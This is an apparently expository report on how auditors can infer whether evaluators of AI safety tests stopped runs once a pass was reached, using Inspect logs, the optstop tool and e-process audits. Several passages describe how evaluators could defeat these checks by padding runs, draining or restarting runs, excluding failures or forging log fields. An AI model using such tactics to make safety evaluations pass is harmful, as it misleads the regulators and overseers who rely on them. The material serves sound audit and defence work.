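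If evaluators who plan each run separately were equally likely to choose 59, 93 or 124 attempts, they would produce this pair of lengths one time in nine. Given these outcomes, an evaluator who stops when the claim is met would always produce it. The pair therefore favours that rule by 9 to 1. A third log that ended at attempt 124 with two failures, at attempts 20 and 80, would raise the ratio to 27 to 1.

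A single log could also overturn the pattern if it shows the evaluator continuing after the claim was met. An evaluator who always makes 93 attempts will often do this. If the model's true failure rate is 1%, 69% of the passing runs under that plan contain either no failure or a single failure after attempt 59, and an evaluator who stops once the claim is met could not have produced any of them. The auditor should therefore look for such runs, and count their absence from a long series as evidence that the evaluator stopped once the claim was met.

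An evaluator who expects this check can easily defeat it by making a few extra attempts after the claim is met, so that the logs end at 63 or 98. If the number of extra attempts is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine, each log is still more likely under this rule than under an arbitrary stop between 1 and 200, but only by a factor of 20. Endings would bunch just above 59, 93 and 124, and the auditor would need more logs to see the pattern. The extra attempts could also produce a failure that undoes the pass. If the true failure rate is 5%, four extra attempts have a 19% chance of doing so. The evaluator could avoid this risk by deleting those four attempts, but that would be falsifying the record rather than optional stopping.

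### Stopping habits in commercial experiments

Researchers studying online commerce have inferred stopping behaviour from patterns across many tests. Companies run A/B tests, in which they show each visitor one of two versions of a web page and compare the results. The person running the test can usually watch the results change day by day.

Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, studied 2,101 A/B tests using daily records of each test's effect and significance. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares tests just past a threshold with tests just short of it. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a jump in stopping at the threshold suggests that crossing it prompted the stop. They concluded that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. They also estimated that this raised the share of false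 discoveries in the affected tests from 33% to 40%.

*A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), a working paper that Miller and Hosanagar (2025) later published as *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, reports a similar search of 2,482 experiments by 245 firms. If firms were stopping as soon as their p-values fell below 0.05, final p-values should pile up just under that threshold. The researchers found little to no evidence of a pile-up, and their simulations indicated that they would probably have detected even a modest one.

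The testing platform's display encouraged the experimenters to stop there. When a result passed 95% confidence, the platform moved it from the "pending" part of the screen to the "actionable" part and changed its colour. Evidence that an evaluator had a motive and a live display is therefore not enough for an auditor to establish the stopping rule.

The two studies used different platforms, thresholds and records, so they don't contradict each other. Daily records are better for inferring a stopping rule, because they include the moments when somebody could have stopped and didn't. Patterns in the data can also easily mislead. In the working paper, the p-values seemed to bunch below 0.05 when plotted in bands 0.04 wide, but not in bands 0.02 wide.

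An auditor could copy the method by recalculating the p-value after every attempt in every run and checking whether runs tend to end just after it crosses 0.05. This requires many runs, and one safety team is unlikely to have thousands of comparable ones. Even a clear pattern would only describe the team's habit. If the team stopped three-quarters of its runs because the p-value had crossed 0.05, the auditor would still not know whether a particular run was one of them.

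### Traces that could decide the matter

With only two logs, most of the evidence for the stopping rule has to come from other records. Inspect, the AI Security Institute (AISI) framework, preserves some decisions better than others.

The limit set at launch is the most direct clue. If the evaluator launched a run of 200 attempts and the log contains 59, the evaluator did not plan to stop that run at 59. A launch limit of 59 is less conclusive, because the evaluator may have been working in batches. Someone who runs 59 attempts, sees a failure, launches 34 more and then perhaps 31 more is stopping once the results support the claim, even though each log shows a completed run of fixed length. An auditor who finds a run of exactly 34 attempts should ask whether it extended an earlier run of 59.

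Inspect normally makes several attempts at once, which gives the auditor another way to check the stopping rule. If ten are under way when the 59th clean result arrives, an evaluator who stops launching new ones and lets the rest finish will have a log of 68 or 69 attempts. If the evaluator interrupts the others instead, their unfinished transcripts stay in the log. A log of exactly 59 attempts, all finished, from a run that made ten at a time therefore points to a limit set at launch. Concurrency also makes the order of the outcomes unclear, so the auditor has to reconstruct it from timestamps before saying that a failure came at attempt 30.

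An evaluator can end an Inspect run by hand and leave it looking complete. AISI's *Control Channel* describes a "drain" command for use "when you've seen enough". It stops new attempts, lets current ones finish and closes the log as usual. Attempts that never started are missing from the log, so an auditor can detect the early stop by comparing the number of completed attempts with the planned total. When someone changes a setting such as a time limit during a run, Inspect records who changed it, when, and any reason they gave. The documentation describes no such fields for the decision to drain or cancel a run, which is the decision an auditor most needs explained.

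Reading results halfway through may leave a trace. If the evaluator asks Inspect to score attempts still in progress, it adds an interim score to their transcripts, and the score stays in the log. But the evaluator can also read the live listings or ask for figures on completed attempts alone, neither of which requires new scoring, so the lack of an interim score is very little evidence that nobody looked. An interim score does show that somebody looked, though an honest evaluator may have done so only to check that the software was working.

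Resumed runs are easier to trace because, according to AISI's *Log Files*, retrying an interrupted run creates a new file with the same task identifier and keeps the old one. AISI's *inspect_ai.log* includes a function that lists failed or cancelled runs that nobody later completed, so an auditor with the whole log directory can find abandoned runs in one step. Individual attempts need the same attention, because an evaluator can cancel one that is going badly and requeue it, and the final counts will reflect only the new try.

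People can also change a finished log. AISI's *inspect log* documents a command that excludes chosen attempts from the results and rewrites the file in place. The history keeps the earlier scores and records an author and a reason, so an honest exclusion is easy to find. A log of 60 attempts with one excluded failure would produce the same headline figure as the log of 59.

Sometimes the stopping rule was coded into the evaluation software. Inspect lets evaluators write a program that skips attempts based on the results so far, and AISI's *Early Stopping* says that the log then contains the program's name, the attempts it skipped and any reasons recorded for skipping them. The evaluator chooses the name and the reasons are optional, so the auditor should read the version of the code that ran.

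A short log may not be evidence of a stopping rule. Inspect can rebuild a log after a crash, and one recovery option marks unfinished attempts as ended by the operator. In late 2026, AISI fixed a fault that made some truncated logs read as empty.

All of this evidence has a weakness that AISI notes when it warns users not to run code from strangers' logs: "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". The evidence is stronger when someone else holds a copy. Inspect stores the IDs that several commercial model providers assign to each request, except for batched requests. An auditor could ask the provider to match those IDs against its own records and look for requests missing from the log. But a developer testing its own model controls both sets of records.

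The ranking below is a judgement about an ordinary case, since nobody seems to have tested how well these traces identify a stopping rule.

| Trace | Strength | What it could settle | How someone could forge or defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's request records | Strong, if the provider is independent | How many attempts there were, and when | Use an account the auditor doesn't know about |
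| Messages sent before the stop | Strong | The intended rule, and sometimes the reason for continuing | Decide in conversation; delete messages or stage them |
| Limit set at launch | Strong for one run | Whether that run ended where it was meant to | Edit the field; launch in batches |
| Cancelled, drained and resumed runs | Fairly strong | Whether a person ended the run, and what they could have seen | Delete the files; rewrite the planned total |
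| Budget approvals | Moderate | The expected size of the test, and any later request for more | Ask for a generous sum that fits every plan |
| Code history | Moderate | Whether a script contained the number 59 before the run | Rebuild the history, unless an outsider has a copy |
| Times of interim scores | Weak, and only if present | Whether somebody looked before the end | Read the results without scoring |
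| Interviews | Weak alone | What the team remembers intending | Agree on a story; misremember sincerely |

Budget approvals deserve more attention than they usually get, because the person who signed one may have no stake in the result. A single approval for 93 attempts, dated before the run, would be strong evidence that the evaluator in the second log had planned 93 from the start. An approval for 59, followed by a request for 34 more sent an hour after the failure, would be hard to explain as a fixed plan.

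Interviews work better with a specific question. The auditor can ask each team member separately what would have happened if attempt 40 had failed. Different answers may mean the team had no settled rule, which is worth reporting.

### When outside knowledge ended the run

A Bayesian doesn't need to know which of the rules considered so far ended the log, because a fixed plan, stopping once the claim is met, and an unrelated deadline all give the same posterior. Starting from a prior that treats every compliance rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 59 clean attempts make it 95.4% probable that the rate is below 5%, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.954. The remaining rule in the table of candidates does affect the posterior.

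Suppose the evaluator stopped because a colleague, testing the same model on similar prompts, had just seen it comply. If the colleague had made three attempts and only the third failed, the evaluator knew of 62 attempts with one failure, and the probability that the failure rate is below 5% is 83%. If the colleague had been testing at the same pace and only their 59th attempt failed, the evaluator knew of 118 attempts with one failure, and the probability is 98.4%. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who learns only that a colleague saw a failure can't tell whether to lower the figure or raise it.

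A textbook section, *Informative stopping rules*, uses an example from a 1967 paper by Roberts. A lake holds an unknown number of fish, and researchers have caught, tagged and released some of them. If, for instance, they kept fishing until they judged the lake nearly empty, their decision to stop would be evidence about how many fish it held.

An evaluator's choice of plan can also be informative, even if the evaluator follows the plan exactly. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) describes a case in which a reader suspects that a pilot experiment prompted a researcher's choice of plan.

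Suppose the evaluator set the number of attempts at 59 after a 40-attempt pilot with two failures, then left the pilot out of the report. If the pilot used comparable prompts and the same model version, the full record is two failures in 99 attempts, and the probability that the failure rate is below 5% is 88%. In that case, the reported 95.4% is too high, even though the evaluator fixed the plan in advance.

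*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that undisclosed optional stopping can't mislead readers who judge by the Bayes factor, which is how many times as probable the data are under one hypothesis as under another. The argument applies to an evaluator who stopped once the claim was met and reported every attempt, but not to one who stopped because of a colleague's result or hid a pilot.

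### Reporting with the rule unsettled

If the auditor finds no sign of outside knowledge but still can't choose between the remaining rules, the report can give the result under each. The percentages for a wrong pass assume a true compliance rate of exactly 5%, and the posteriors assume the uniform prior.

| Rule the evaluator may have followed | Wrong passes: log of 59, no failures | Wrong passes: log of 93, one failure | Posterior probability that the rate is below 5% |
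|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts fixed in advance | 4.85% | 5.0% | 95.4% for the log of 59; 95.2% for the log of 93 |
| Stop once the claim is met, giving up after 93 | 7.5% | 7.5% | The same |
| Stop once the claim is met, giving up after 124 | 9.3% | 9.3% | The same |

A deadline unrelated to the results can go in the first row. The auditor shouldn't average the rows into one error probability, because the evaluator followed only one rule and the average wouldn't be the error probability for any of them. Mayo's definition counts only the looks up to the actual stop, so under it, uncertainty about the rule matters only for the log of 93 attempts.

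Some statisticians would drop the higher figures. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that a researcher who conceals earlier looks has to confine the inference to the final sample size, so the error rate for that inference can still be calculated and isn't inflated. On this view the second log is a test of 93 attempts with a 5.0% error rate. But that rate covers only one test at one sample size. A regulator deciding whether to rely on an evaluator's passes wants to know how often the evaluator would pass an unsafe model, which depends on every chance the model gets to pass.

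*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) defends testing until the result is significant, arguing that the effect could go in either direction. An evaluator who stops only when the model passes can't use this defence.

The report can also include the Bayes factor, which for the log of 59, comparing rates of 1% and 5%, is 11.4 whatever the rule. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* also proposes a figure for the planning stage, the chance of a correct rejection divided by the chance of a false one. Here that is a 1% model's chance of passing divided by a 5% model's. It is 11.4 for a fixed plan of 59 attempts, 10.5 if the evaluator would have gone on to 93, and 9.7 if the evaluator would have gone on to 124. An auditor who doesn't know the rule can't tell which figure applies, but can report the range to show readers that the uncertainty makes little difference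 here.

The posterior also assumes that the compliance rate was constant throughout the run, and Gelman warns that a data-dependent stopping rule makes an analysis less robust to drift that the analysis doesn't allow for. In the second log, the only failure came at attempt 30 and the next 63 attempts were clean. If the developer had strengthened a filter after the failure, those 63 attempts would have tested the new system, and the 95.2% would apply to neither version. The auditor should check that the model version and its safeguards didn't change during the run.

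For the first log, an entry in the audit report might read:

> The log contains 59 attempts and no failures. The developer could not produce a plan. The launch limit was 59, and we could not establish whether the team would have continued after a failure. If the team would have stopped, a model with a true compliance rate of 5% would pass 4.85% of the time. If the team would have continued to 93 attempts, the same model would pass 7.5% of the time. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the rate is below 5% is 95.4% in both cases. This assumes that there were no unreported attempts and that nothing learned outside the log influenced the choice of 59 or the decision to stop.

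## optstop: software that stops an evaluation and records why

An auditor would have less to infer if a program applied the stopping rule and recorded why it stopped. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free program that does this for Inspect. Its main purpose is to save money. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations of advanced models now use hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). A plan that repeats every task the same number of times keeps using tokens after the result is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method and its tests.

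### When optstop ends a run

A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability, which is 97% by default in optstop. Under the precision rule, testing ends when this interval becomes narrower than a width the evaluator chooses. With a width of 0.05, testing stops once the success rate is estimated to within about 2.5 percentage points either way.

In a simplified version of the rule, an evaluator starts by treating every compliance rate as equally likely and checks the interval after each attempt. If the model never complies with a harmful request, the interval becomes narrower than 0.05 after 68 attempts. If it complies once in those 68, the evaluator needs 104 attempts. If it complies half the time, the evaluator needs almost 1,900.

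The results still affect when testing ends, but the evaluator no longer gets a second chance to pass the model. Suppose the model passes only if the whole interval lies below 5%. After one failure in 104 attempts, the interval extends just above 5%, so the model can pass only by completing 68 attempts without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would pass 3.1% of the time, compared with 9.3% under the evaluator who was willing to stop at 59, 93 or 124 attempts.

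The psychologist John Kruschke recommended this kind of rule in *optional stopping in data collection* (2013). He pointed out that pollsters sample until their margin of error is small enough, and that people would object if they sampled until one candidate was ahead. In his simulations of a biased coin, rules that stopped on a striking result exaggerated the bias, while the precision rule did not. He acknowledged that the interval's width depends on the true rate, but thought this hardly noticeable unless the rate is extreme, as safety evaluators often hope it will be.

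optstop applies its rules at two levels. When the model tries one prompt several times, the program can stop repeating that prompt once its interval is narrow enough. It also collects prompts into groupings, usually one model on one task, and can end the whole grouping once the interval for the average success rate is narrow enough. Some prompts may then go untried.

For pass-or-fail scores, the success rate on prompt i is

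**θᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(μ + σzᵢ))**

where μ sets the typical rate in the grouping, σ sets how much prompts differ, and zᵢ is how far prompt i lies from the typical one. The program estimates all of these together, so a prompt with few attempts gets an estimate close to the group's. The default prior for μ is centred on a 50% success rate and gives about 95% probability to rates between 5% and 95%.

The stabilisation rule is a fallback for intervals that stay wide. Each time optstop recalculates the interval, it fits a straight line through the most recent widths (15 by default). It stops if the line is almost flat and the decline isn't speeding up again. This rule can stop a grouping while its interval is still wide, so the reader needs to see the final width as well as the reason for stopping. If neither rule applies, the grouping runs to its planned end.

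A short run can miss a rare success, so optstop applies stricter stopping rules when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 0.05 becomes 0.01 in practice. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

This safeguard works only for low scores, so whether it applies depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. A model that rarely gives harmful answers scores near 0% if each harmful answer counts as a success, and the safeguard can then apply. If the evaluator counts refusals instead, the same model scores close to 100% and the safeguard has no effect.

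### Nine settings, stopped and unstopped

Pilditch tested optstop in shadow mode, in which Inspect completes the planned run and optstop records where it would have stopped. He used nine settings, covering three kinds of score at three levels of performance, and none was a safety evaluation. For the pass-or-fail scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered hard maths problems (about 5% correct), and GPT-4o answered graduate-level science questions (about 50%) and general-knowledge questions (about 83%). In the other six settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did writing tasks, and Pilditch limited the length of its answers to vary their quality.

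Eight settings each had 2,000 planned attempts, ten for each of 200 prompts. The science test had only 198 prompts, so it had 1,980 planned attempts.

| Type of score | Attempts saved | Average gap between stopped and full-run scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Settings in which a prompt-by-prompt comparison found no meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59–84% | 0.006 | 1 of 3 |
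| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 0.001 | 2 of 3 |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 0.011 | 3 of 3 |

Across all nine settings, optstop would have saved 81% of attempts on average and changed the score by 0.006. The comparison in the last column was undecided in three settings and did not show a meaningful difference in any. When Pilditch pooled the nine comparisons, the average effect of stopping was +0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003.

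That pooled figure leaves out prompts that the model hadn't tried before the stop, because they have no stopped score to compare. In the continuous setting with the longest answers, optstop would have stopped after trying 100 of the 200 prompts. The overall score at that point differed from the full run's by 0.022, the largest gap in the experiment, but comparing only those 100 prompts gave a difference of 0.003. Most of the gap therefore came from which prompts happened to come first.

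Random order reduces this problem. Pilditch replayed the stored results in shuffled orders and found that, for continuous scores, the choice of prompts added an average error of no more than 0.002. Inspect can shuffle prompts but doesn't by default, so an auditor should check that setting. The abstract of *Knowing When to Stop* on the site of the machine-learning conference ICML describes the method as preserving "full benchmark coverage", but the released paper claims only that every prompt remains eligible.

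The savings also depend on how much longer the planned run was than it needed to be. Pilditch drew fixed-size samples in random order, of the same lengths as the stopped runs. On average, their scores came within 0.017 of the full score for pass-or-fail tests and 0.003 for continuous ones. An evaluator who had planned those shorter runs would have saved just as much. optstop's advantage is that it can find a suitable length when nobody knows it in advance.

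### Testing the safeguard

The lowest success rate in these settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered the safeguard. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data, with 200 prompts and ten attempts at each. In the hardest case, the intended success rate was 1%, but the simulated model succeeded in 0.65% of the 2,000 attempts.

| Width multiplied by | Attempts before stopping | Estimated success rate |
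|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safeguard) | 120 | 2.7% |
| 5 (the default) | 910 | 0.8% |
| 10 or 50 | 1,590–1,920 | Slightly more accurate |

The safeguard helped once it was active, but Pilditch had set it to engage below 10% instead of the default 1%. Without the safeguard, the estimate after 120 attempts was 2.7%, partly because the prior gives little weight to very low rates. If optstop compares this estimate with the threshold, the safeguard would still have been off under the default setting, and the run could have stopped at that point.

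The simplified evaluator would have the same problem. The precision rule would end a clean run after 68 attempts, when the posterior mean is 1.4%, still above 1%. If a run has few or no harmful answers, the auditor should check the record to see whether the safeguard ever engaged.

There is even less evidence about the stabilisation rule. Pilditch tested it with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default, and it stopped all nine simulated runs. With the default settings, it would not have stopped any of the nine main runs.

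### Why 94% intervals can be right 80% of the time

Pilditch justifies stopping on precision with the stopping rule principle, from which he concludes that Bayesian inferences are valid whatever rule ended data collection. He concedes that the principle doesn't strictly cover single prompts, because it requires a fixed prior and theirs is recalculated from the results so far. He argues that this prior matters less as attempts accumulate, and that the important decisions concern whole groupings, which do have a fixed prior. The exception would have made little difference with ten pass-or-fail attempts per prompt, because the interval for a single prompt can't narrow to a width near 0.05 in so few attempts.

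Pilditch also reports a simulation that seems to undermine his argument. He set the true average success rate at nine values from 0% to 100%, generated data for 20, 50 or 100 prompts, and calculated 94% credible intervals. When the true rate was between 5% and 95%, the intervals contained it only about 80% of the time. He attributes the shortfall to "finite-sample calibration", meaning the intervals are less reliable with limited data.

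Early stopping can't have caused the shortfall, because every simulated run had a fixed length. The result is also consistent with the stopping rule principle, which implies that the same data should give the same interval whatever ended the run, but doesn't guarantee that such intervals will contain the true value often enough.

The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the prior, so coverage at a particular true rate may be below 94%. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) gives a similar average result for posterior odds, provided the prior doesn't depend on when testing stops. Pilditch chose the true rates himself instead of drawing them from the prior, so the guarantee doesn't cover what his simulation measured.

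De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, simulated experiments that stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1, or at 25 observations. When they drew the effect size from the prior, the stated odds were accurate on average. When they fixed it at one plausible value, the odds were somewhat inaccurate in experiments of fixed length and much more so with optional stopping. Their rule stopped on strong evidence, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to a rule based on precision. But optstop's default prior is also a convenient choice and doesn't describe how often real models comply with harmful requests.

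Most of the shortfall in Pilditch's simulation probably has a simpler cause, which he touches on when he notes that the method estimates the population average only indirectly. The interval describes the average success rate on the prompts tested, but the simulation checked it against the average for all the prompts that could have been drawn. The error therefore comes from chance in both the model's answers and the selection of prompts. With ten attempts per prompt and the spread of difficulty that Pilditch simulated, these two sources contribute equally to the variance, but the interval accounts for only the first. A 94% interval normally extends 1.88 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Leaving out half the variance reduces this to 1.88/√2, or 1.33, which gives coverage of about 82%.

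If this explanation is right, adding prompts won't close the gap, because it shrinks both kinds of error at the same rate. Repeating the same prompts would make coverage worse, since the interval would narrow while the uncertainty about other prompts remained. This is harmless if the evaluator wants to know how a model performs on these 200 prompts, but it is a serious problem for claims about harmful requests in general, which is how developers usually mean their safety claims.

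A critic who judges methods by their error probabilities would want a simulation of the whole procedure, including the stops, with true rates near the pass mark. It would show how often the interval misses the true rate and how often an unsafe model passes. Pilditch's replays come closest. In 90 replays of the pass-or-fail and continuous data, the interval at the stop always contained the full run's estimate, but that estimate came from the same data and could be wrong.

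Statisticians who study such rules disagree about how far to trust a narrow interval. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) shows that stopping when an ordinary confidence interval is narrow enough gives an interval that is valid asymptotically, as the amount of data grows without limit. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) criticises an earlier researcher for assuming that such an interval keeps its stated confidence level in general. *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (2017) instead designs stopping rules for estimating success rates based on coverage, which is how often the resulting intervals contain the true rate.

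Even the simplified evaluator falls slightly short of this standard. After 68 clean attempts, the 97% interval ends just below 5%. If the true rate is exactly 5%, this outcome alone makes the interval miss the true rate in 3.1% of runs, more than the 3% implied by a 97% interval.

### Replaying a stop

For an auditor, optstop's records may be more useful than the savings from stopping early. The software records every stopping decision and the reason for it, whereas AISI makes recording a reason optional in Inspect. In shadow mode, optstop also records the attempt at which the grouping first met the criteria, which rule applied, and the history of the stabilisation check.

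The auditor can then rerun the stopping decision without access to the AI model, but needs the scores in their original order, all the settings, the random seed, and the same software and hardware. With these, optstop produces the same intervals and decision, and the auditor can confirm that the interval was too wide at every earlier check and narrow enough at the last one. A persistent evaluator who stopped by hand at a favourable moment would usually fail this test.

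The order of the scores can change the stopping point. For the 0-to-10 ratings, shuffling the prompts raised the savings from 57–92% to about 96–97%. The seed can also change the stopping point, because optstop estimates its intervals by random sampling. In the safeguard test, repeated analyses of identical data sometimes stopped at different points, especially when the multiplier was 50.

A small mismatch in run length can have a harmless explanation. In one test, optstop in shadow mode would have stopped at attempt 247, while the live run ended at 259. Pilditch attributes the difference to attempts already under way when the decision to stop was made. An auditor who finds twelve extra attempts should check their start times before suspecting that somebody kept the run going.

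A successful replay shows that the recorded settings would have ended the run there, but other settings might have done the same. In the simplified example, the interval is 0.0503 wide after 67 clean attempts and 0.0496 after 68, so any target between those widths stops the run at 68. A recorded target of 0.05 looks like one a person would choose in advance, while a target of 0.0497 would need explaining.

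### Choices that stay with the evaluator

In *optional stopping in data collection*, Kruschke admits that people can game the precision rule. A researcher can collect data until the result is favourable, then claim that the interval's width at that point was the target all along. Suppose the simplified evaluator has one failure in the first 68 attempts and continues to 105, where the whole interval first falls below 5%. The evaluator then records a target of 0.0495, which would have ended this run at 105. For a model with a true rate of 5%, this second chance to pass raises the probability of a wrong pass from 3.1% to 4.7%. The replay would still succeed, because the stop agrees with the recorded target.

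An auditor therefore has to ask about several decisions that people make outside the program:

- **The width.** In one test with 1,500 planned attempts, optstop stopped after 117 with a target of 0.2 and after 608 with a target of 0.05. The evaluator should explain why the chosen width is narrow enough for the safety claim.
- **The grouping of tasks.** Suppose a model never complies with harmful requests in English but complies with 8% of them in another language. An evaluator who puts equal numbers of both into one grouping would estimate an average of about 4%, below the 5% limit. Separate groupings would reveal the problem but need more attempts.
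- **The prior and the scoring.** An evaluator can centre the prior on an earlier result, which may make the run stop sooner. The auditor should find out where that result came from and whether a high score means safe or dangerous behaviour.
- **When somebody fixed the settings.** A timestamped commitment can show that the width and groupings came before the results. A settings file saved with the finished log can't show this by itself.
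- **Whether optstop ended the run or the evaluator applied it afterwards.** The program can also analyse completed evaluations. This is a sensible way to try it out, but an evaluator could test several widths on the same data and report the stopping point with the best score. If the full results exist, the auditor should ask for them.
- **Whether the evaluator restarted the run.** optstop bases its decision on one run's data, so its record of a published run can be complete even if the evaluator discarded others. The auditor still needs the other logs or an independent count of starts.

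## Adaptive audits that need no fixed stopping rule

optstop takes the decision to stop away from the evaluator, but many people who test AI systems would rather keep it. They try a few cases, notice where the system struggles, try more like those, and stop when they think they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what anyone can conclude from such a search, which often covers only 10 to 50 cases. The paper's "auditor" chooses and runs the tests, which is the evaluator's job in the earlier examples.

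The results don't measure the system's average performance, because the evaluator went looking for hard cases. An ordinary p-value isn't valid either, because checking the results repeatedly inflates its error rate. Zhou and colleagues instead use e-processes, whose error guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops.

### Betting against a hypothesis

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it as a player's money in a betting game. The player starts with $1 and bets on each outcome before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average. A player who has multiplied her money many times therefore has evidence that the hypothesis is false.

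Suppose the hypothesis is that a system passes at least 90% of cases, and an evaluator bets that it passes only 70%. Each result multiplies the evaluator's money by its probability under the bet, divided by its probability under the hypothesis:

- a failure multiplies it by 0.30/0.10 = 3
- a pass multiplies it by 0.70/0.90 = 0.78

If the true pass rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the system passes 95% of cases, the average is 0.89 and the evaluator tends to lose money.

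Formally, an e-process never goes below zero, and its average value when the player stops is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, whatever stopping rule she uses. The rule can use everything seen so far, but not outcomes still to come. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the stopping rule needs no other restriction because the value can't go negative. In the betting game, this means the player can't borrow. A gambler with unlimited credit could keep doubling the stake until a win, but a player who can't borrow may run out of money before she wins.

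The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that

**P(the value ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α**

when the hypothesis is true. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a plain version of Ville's inequality: in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. Likewise, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake is at most 5%. The reason is the one Savage gave for two hypotheses stated in advance: if a player reached $20 more often than that, her average would exceed $1. Ville's inequality also covers players who change their bets as they learn.

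An evaluator who rejects the hypothesis only if the value reaches 20 will therefore raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Stopping early because of tiredness, a lack of money or a result that looks good can't increase that rate, because an evaluator who stops early reaches 20 no more often than one who never stops.

Three failures in a row bring the value to 27, which is enough to reject the claim of a 90% pass rate. Four failures and six passes bring it to 17.9, which isn't enough, but the evaluator may have been able to reject the claim earlier, depending on the order of results. If the tenth result was a pass, for example, the value was 23.1 after the ninth. Of the 210 possible orders, 130 reach the threshold of 20 at some point. Ramdas and colleagues show that a test can use the highest value reached so far, so an auditor needs the order of results, not just the totals, to check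 the result of such a test.

A low value, such as the 0.08 after ten passes, is not evidence that the system is good. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) point out in *E-values as statistical evidence* that a player can also fail to make money by betting badly or hardly betting at all. To show that a system meets a standard, someone has to bet against the hypothesis that it doesn't.

### The price of stopping freely

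An evaluator who planned ten attempts and made exactly ten can calculate an ordinary p-value, which is 0.013 for four failures. The betting version of the p-value is one divided by the highest value reached. If the highest value was the final 17.9, the betting p-value is 0.056, just too high to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

The table compares the betting method with two fixed plans. One rejects the 90% claim if four or more of 10 attempts fail, and the other rejects it if five or more of 20 fail.

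| Attempts allowed | Fixed plan catches a 70% system | Bet catches a 70% system | False alarms for a 90% system: fixed plan | False alarms for a 90% system: bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 28% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 76% | 62% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| No limit | Not possible | 100% | Not possible | About 3.3% |

If the evaluator did follow a plan of 20 attempts, betting lowers the chance of catching a bad system from 76% to 62%. But it lets the evaluator continue after attempt 20 without exceeding the 5% limit.

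The bet's false alarm rate stays below 5% partly because each failure triples the value, so when the value crosses 20 it usually ends up well above it. An evaluator can recover some of the lost power by committing to a maximum number of attempts. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that this allows a lower threshold. With a limit of 20 attempts, the threshold here could drop to 17.9, and a 90% system would still cause a false alarm only 2.5% of the time. The log with four failures and six passes would then be enough to reject the claim. But the guarantee might not hold if testing continued past attempt 20, so an auditor would again need evidence of what the evaluator had planned.

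The choice of bet can reduce efficiency more than the freedom to stop does. If the system's true pass rate is 85%, it falls short of the 90% standard, but a bet on 70% will usually lose money. A bet on 85% would make money, but it would need around 250 or more attempts on average to reach 20. If the true rate is 70%, a bet on 70% needs only about 20 to 25. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, likewise finds that the loss of efficiency depends on how well the bet matches the truth and how long monitoring continues. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) raises the same concern about medical trials, where a poor bet can mean enrolling more patients.

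### Two opposed hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a group of cases that is large enough to matter and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. In their experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of all cases. They test two hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system has one.
- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that this auditor's search strategy will find a failure mode and keep returning to failing groups. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

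In each round, the evaluator chooses a group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system will fail. If no failure mode exists, every large enough group meets the threshold, so the evaluator can't expect to profit from any of them. This lets the evaluator move between groups as the results come in. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that Ville's inequality alone isn't enough, because it covers when to stop but not changes to the experiment or the bets. Each new bet also has to be fair given everything that has happened so far.

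Testing the auditor's hypothesis takes longer, because a strategy that has found nothing might succeed on the next attempt. Zhou and colleagues therefore give the auditor m attempts to find a failure mode. They prove that until those attempts are used up, no test that limits false passes to 5% can have more than a 5% chance of correctly passing a system. Once they are used up, the evaluator places a second series of bets, this time that the system will do better than the threshold. The audit ends when either series reaches 20. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the overall chance of a false rejection remains at most 5%.

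Passing an audit shows that a system has no failure modes only if the search strategy is good enough. Zhou and colleagues call a strategy asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the groups it chooses eventually fall below the threshold and stay there. With such a strategy, exactly one of the two hypotheses is true as the budget grows without limit, so rejecting the auditor's hypothesis amounts to certifying the system. Random sampling with a suitable statistical model can meet this condition, and so can some algorithms that learn where to search next.

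However, this result applies to unlimited budgets and doesn't show how good a strategy is after 40 attempts. There is also no obvious way to prove that a human expert's intuition meets the condition. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining expert knowledge, which helps when data are scarce, with an algorithm that will eventually search everywhere.

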